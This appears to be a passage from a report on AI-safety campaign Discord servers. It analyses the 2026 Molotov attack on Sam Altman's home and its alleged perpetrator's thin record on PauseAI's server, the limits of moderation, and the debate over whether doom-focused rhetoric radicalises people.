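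These sources favour unusual events. Organisers write about models they released and marches they held, and leaks usually concern something embarrassing. Neither organisers nor leakers are interested in an ordinary week in which three newcomers ask questions and one gets an answer, but a record of that week would be better evidence of whether a server works than a famous success or a scandal.

There appears to be no published systematic study of AI safety servers, although a small one could easily have been missed. Aquino and colleagues describe Discord in general as underexplored compared with other social networks. The interviews with developers from 14 open language-model projects, including people familiar with EleutherAI's server, are closer to the subject, but they record what participants remembered and thought rather than what happened in the channels.

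Researchers could do a useful study without publishing anyone's messages. With permission from Discord and the server's administrators, and notice to its members, they could count how many newcomers posted a question, how many got a reply, and how many were still taking part six months later. EleutherAI has the longest history to examine, with more than six years of mostly written discussion, but messages that members have deleted would be missing.

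## What did the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home show about open campaign servers?

The attack showed that a campaign may know little about someone who has been on its public server for years. The accused man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server in about two years, and its moderators had given him one warning. The case is much weaker evidence on whether such servers push people towards violence or hold them back, although campaigners and their critics have both cited it in that debate.

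### The attack and the charges

Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston area, has pleaded not guilty, and what follows is the prosecution's account. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that he travelled from Texas to San Francisco, where Altman owns two neighbouring houses. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, he threw a lit Molotov cocktail that set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit its glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

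Villalobos believes Moreno-Gama wrote the document, which has three parts. In the first, headed "Your Last Warning", the author says he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and lists names and addresses of people who appear to be AI executives, board members and investors. He also wrote that anyone who was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes" had to lead by example. The second part is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

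San Francisco prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with eight state offences, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Two are for the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard at the house. WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026) gives the possible state penalties as 19 years to life. Courthouse News reported that federal prosecutors also charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts firebombs as firearms, so the second charge doesn't depend on a gun, though police did find one after a housekeeper came across it in a hotel room registered to him.

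The prosecution and defense mostly disagree about what the defendant intended. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). Diamond Ward, the defendant's public defender, called it "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). To convict him of attempted murder, prosecutors must prove he meant to kill. The document is strong evidence of intent if he wrote it, but his state of mind at the time also matters.

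### The evidence about his mental health

Ward said in April that Moreno-Gama was autistic and had been in an "acute mental health crisis" (Associated Press, *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May, and a judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation the same day (Associated Press, 2026).

At a bail hearing later that month, Ward said the defendant was a young man who had attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record. She said his mental health had then declined and he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis. He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, she said, and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, answered that he had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun and find Altman. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of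 the doctor's report it gave her.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person with psychosis can still plan a journey. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public and kept him in custody. This finding concerns the risk of releasing him before trial and doesn't settle whether he is guilty.

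The latest detailed court news is from 8 July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. She also said he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which a judge would decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. It is unclear what happened at that hearing, and there was no known verdict in either case as of December 2026.

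It's also not certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June, San Francisco police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if somebody did help him, much of the public argument about the case is wrong to treat him as an isolated individual.

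### The Discord record

Online commentators described Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI activist. In *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI replied that he had joined its public server about two years earlier but had no role, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. It counted 34 messages from him, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him "out of caution" about one message they thought was ambiguous. PauseAI banned him after it heard about the attack.

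Fortune quotes one of the messages, from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI didn't say whether this or another message led to the warning.

He had also joined a public online forum run by Stop AI, the smaller group that favours civil disobedience. Stop AI said that several months before the attack, he introduced himself there and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to the group, someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped using the forum.

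Discord also banned him, citing "off-platform behavior", according to WTOP. This wording suggests that the company acted because of the alleged attack and doesn't imply that his messages broke its rules.

Sources disagree about the origin of a remark about "Luigi'ing", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing a health insurance executive in 2024. Some websites put the remark on Stop AI's server, while the *Wall Street Journal* reportedly traced it to a conversation with podcast producers. Fortune doesn't mention it in its account of what Moreno-Gama posted on the two groups' forums. No moderator could have seen a remark made to podcast producers, so it shouldn't count as part of the Discord record until someone produces the original.

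### What could moderators have known?

Looking back, it's easy to collect the warning signs into one list. PauseAI's moderators could have seen only some of them at the time.

| When | What reportedly happened | Could PauseAI's moderators have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2024 | He joined PauseAI's server | Yes |
| Date not published | He posted an ambiguous message | Yes, and they warned him |
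| 3 December 2025 | He wrote that it was "time to actually act" | Yes |
| Several months before the attack | He asked Stop AI's forum about speaking of violence | Only if they read that forum too |
| February 2026 | He began seeing a psychiatrist, according to his lawyer | No |
| The weeks before the attack | He planned the trip and got a gun, according to prosecutors | No |
| 10 April 2026 | He emailed the document to people at his former college | No |

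The December message looks sinister now, but on a campaign server a volunteer about to order 500 flyers could have posted the same sentence.

A stricter rule would have flagged many harmless people. Suppose moderators had a method that identified 90% of future attackers and wrongly flagged only 2% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and probably better than moderators could achieve. On a server with 1,500 people, the last size PauseAI published, the method would flag about 30 harmless members, even if the server had no future attackers, which is presumably the usual case. Moderators could talk to 30 people, but they couldn't reasonably report them all to the police.

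The question on Stop AI's forum is more worrying but still ambiguous, since a nervous newcomer might ask it to find out how strict the rules were. Someone who knew about both the question and PauseAI's warning would have had more reason for concern than either group had separately. Neither group's account mentions telling the other. The groups had split over tactics, and sharing lists of suspicious members would raise privacy problems, especially for people who use different usernames in different places.

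Stop AI's firm answer kept talk of violence off the forum, which is what a moderator normally wants. The drawback was that the man then went quiet, so nobody there could learn what he was thinking or try to change his mind. A private conversation after that answer, or after PauseAI's warning, might have revealed more. PauseAI doesn't mention having had one. But he could have lied, and volunteer moderators aren't trained to assess psychosis.

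### Keeping the messages

When PauseAI's moderators ban someone, they normally delete that person's messages too. A moderator had begun deleting Moreno-Gama's messages when colleagues realised they might matter to an investigation and stopped the deletion. PauseAI didn't say how many had already been deleted.

This routine makes sense for spam but is a bad one to follow after a serious crime. Investigators might still have got the deleted messages from Discord, which can keep copies of public posts for a time, but other people would have had to take PauseAI's word for what they contained. Deleting them would also have hurt PauseAI. Its best defence is that he said very little and never called for violence, and deleting the evidence for that, even innocently, would have looked like a cover-up.

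A group can ban the account, which stops new messages, and leave the old ones in place until someone senior has decided what to do. If a message is too dangerous to leave in public, moderators can first save it along with its date, its ID number and the replies around it. A screenshot of a single sentence would be less useful, since the meaning of "it's time to actually act" depends on whether people were discussing petitions or sabotage. The saved copy would also contain other members' words, so only a few people should have access to it.

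PauseAI disclosed the mistake when it could have left it out. But the count of 34 messages and the description of them come from PauseAI, and most outsiders have no practical way to check either.

### The threat at OpenAI in November 2025

About five months before the attack, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Fortune, callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices in the city to "murder people". Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

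The two cases, which critics often mention together, pose different problems for a campaign. Moreno-Gama was a stranger who rarely posted. Kirchner had helped start his group and had protested alongside its members, so they had a much better chance of noticing a change in him. In November callers warned the police about Kirchner, the police could then warn OpenAI, and no attack followed. There is no report of a similar warning about Moreno-Gama.

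Closing a forum to strangers would not have helped with Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI. Forms, interviews and volunteer agreements can screen new members, but a founder has already passed those checks or helped write them. For this kind of risk, a group needs members who are willing to report a friend and leaders who can remove another leader. It's unclear whether Stop AI removed Kirchner before or after the alleged threat.

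### The argument over radicalisation

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, holds the movement's language partly responsible. She told Fortune that extreme action shouldn't be surprising when prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that human extinction is imminent. In her view, "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicalised even if nobody calls for violence. She called the November lockdown one of several warning signs and asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility.

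Weiss-Blatt's main example is *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which the podcast host John Sherman interviews Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US. Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive AI that is smarter than people. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but says that Elmore "is raising the stakes about doom". The film's title resembles Moreno-Gama's "close to midnight" message, but midnight has been a common image for catastrophe since the Doomsday Clock of the 1940s, so the resemblance doesn't show that he had watched the film.

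Some of the evidence supports Weiss-Blatt. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he feared the same thing PauseAI fears and described it in similar terms. Someone who sincerely believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that ordinary politics is too slow, and a campaign that stresses how little time is left can strengthen that impression.

But this argument is about ideas and has little to do with Discord. Yudkowsky publishes books, Sherman makes films, and leaders of AI companies have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. Moreno-Gama could have come across all of this without joining a server. If the rhetoric is the problem, closing PauseAI's server would remove very little of it. Weiss-Blatt also doesn't resolve what people should say if they think the danger is real. They can avoid dehumanising anyone and admit how uncertain their predictions are, but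 they can't honestly call a risk of extinction minor.

PauseAI argues nearly the opposite, that frightened people look for something to do and a peaceful movement gives them petitions, protests and meetings with politicians. Without one, it says, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Fortune that nonviolent organising mattered more than ever because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

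This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama is an awkward example. He had access to PauseAI's peaceful outlet for two years and apparently never used it. PauseAI can reasonably answer that reading a chat server is very different from taking part in a campaign, and Elmore pointed out that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". But that means the open server by itself gave him little or no protection. Any protective effect would have to come from the calls, teams and local meetings, which reach far fewer people. Ward also said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" on AI, so he may have tried peaceful action somewhere else before the attack.

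PauseAI claims credit for calming people but denies any influence over a man who spent two years on its server. Both claims can be true only if the group influences active members but not silent ones, and it offers no evidence for that.

Elmore mainly wanted to distinguish PauseAI US from the international group. She was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack. She told Fortune that the server belonged to the international group, that PauseAI US organised in separate channels, and that campaigners were "being really smeared". She also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers, but vetting would have made little difference here because anyone can post on the public part of the server without volunteering.

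Mauro Lubrano, who teaches at the University of Bath and wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, distinguishes groups that want to destroy technology through violence from those that want to regulate or pause it. He said people easily confuse the two, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He advised governments and companies to engage with critics of AI. In his account, the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked machinery in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after their complaints were ignored.

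Lubrano is right about the groups, since PauseAI's demands for a treaty and independent audits have nothing in common with a list of executives' home addresses. But Weiss-Blatt is worried about individuals, who can agree with a moderate group's diagnosis and reject its methods. Lubrano's Luddite example also qualifies PauseAI's argument, because it suggests that a peaceful outlet may stop restraining people if they conclude that nobody in power is listening.

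Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to SFist's *Young man who came from Texas to allegedly kill Sam Altman* (2026). Campaigners could easily do some of this, for example by keeping executives' homes and families out of their protests. They would find it harder to accept that describing the risk as they see it is itself an escalation.

### Why one case can't settle it

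If a court convicts Moreno-Gama, PauseAI's server will have had one known attacker among at least 1,500 people. Even if those people were a random sample, one case in 1,500 would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 270. They are not a random sample, because critics picked out this server after the attack and nobody counts the servers that have never had an attacker.

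The more important number is how often equally frightened people who never joined such a server turn violent, and it is missing. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether the server made violence more or less likely. Anyone the server restrained would also be hard to count, because they would have done nothing newsworthy and might not know that they would otherwise have acted.

The order of events doesn't clarify the server's role much either. Moreno-Gama joined it and later, by his lawyer's account, became ill. Fear of extinction might have worsened his illness, or the illness might have led him to plan violence over a belief he had held peacefully. The server could also have been incidental to both. His psychiatric records might help a court choose between these explanations, but most are private, and even a guilty verdict would establish only what he did and intended.

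Attacks are too rare to study directly, but PauseAI could study its applicants' attitudes. It could choose at random who gets an onboarding call first, then survey all the applicants anonymously a few months later about despair and support for violence. If those who had already received calls were less despairing, that would be modest evidence for the peaceful-outlet argument. Some applicants would hide their real views, and the most dangerous might not reply.

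### What the groups changed afterwards

Neither group announced much change. PauseAI invited journalists and investigators to get in touch and promised to "keep our community spaces moderated and our standards clear", which it was already doing, but it named no new rule for the server. It also did not say it had changed its practice of deleting banned members' messages, although its own account showed why it should. It may have made changes later without publicising them.

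Stop AI, which had removed its founders before the attack, restated its commitment to nonviolence. Sizemore said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but that the group would keep protesting at AI companies' headquarters in San Francisco.

PauseAI later broke with the leadership of PauseAI US, partly over nonviolence. The attack may have made PauseAI more sensitive to the subject, but in its public explanation PauseAI did not attribute the break to the attack.
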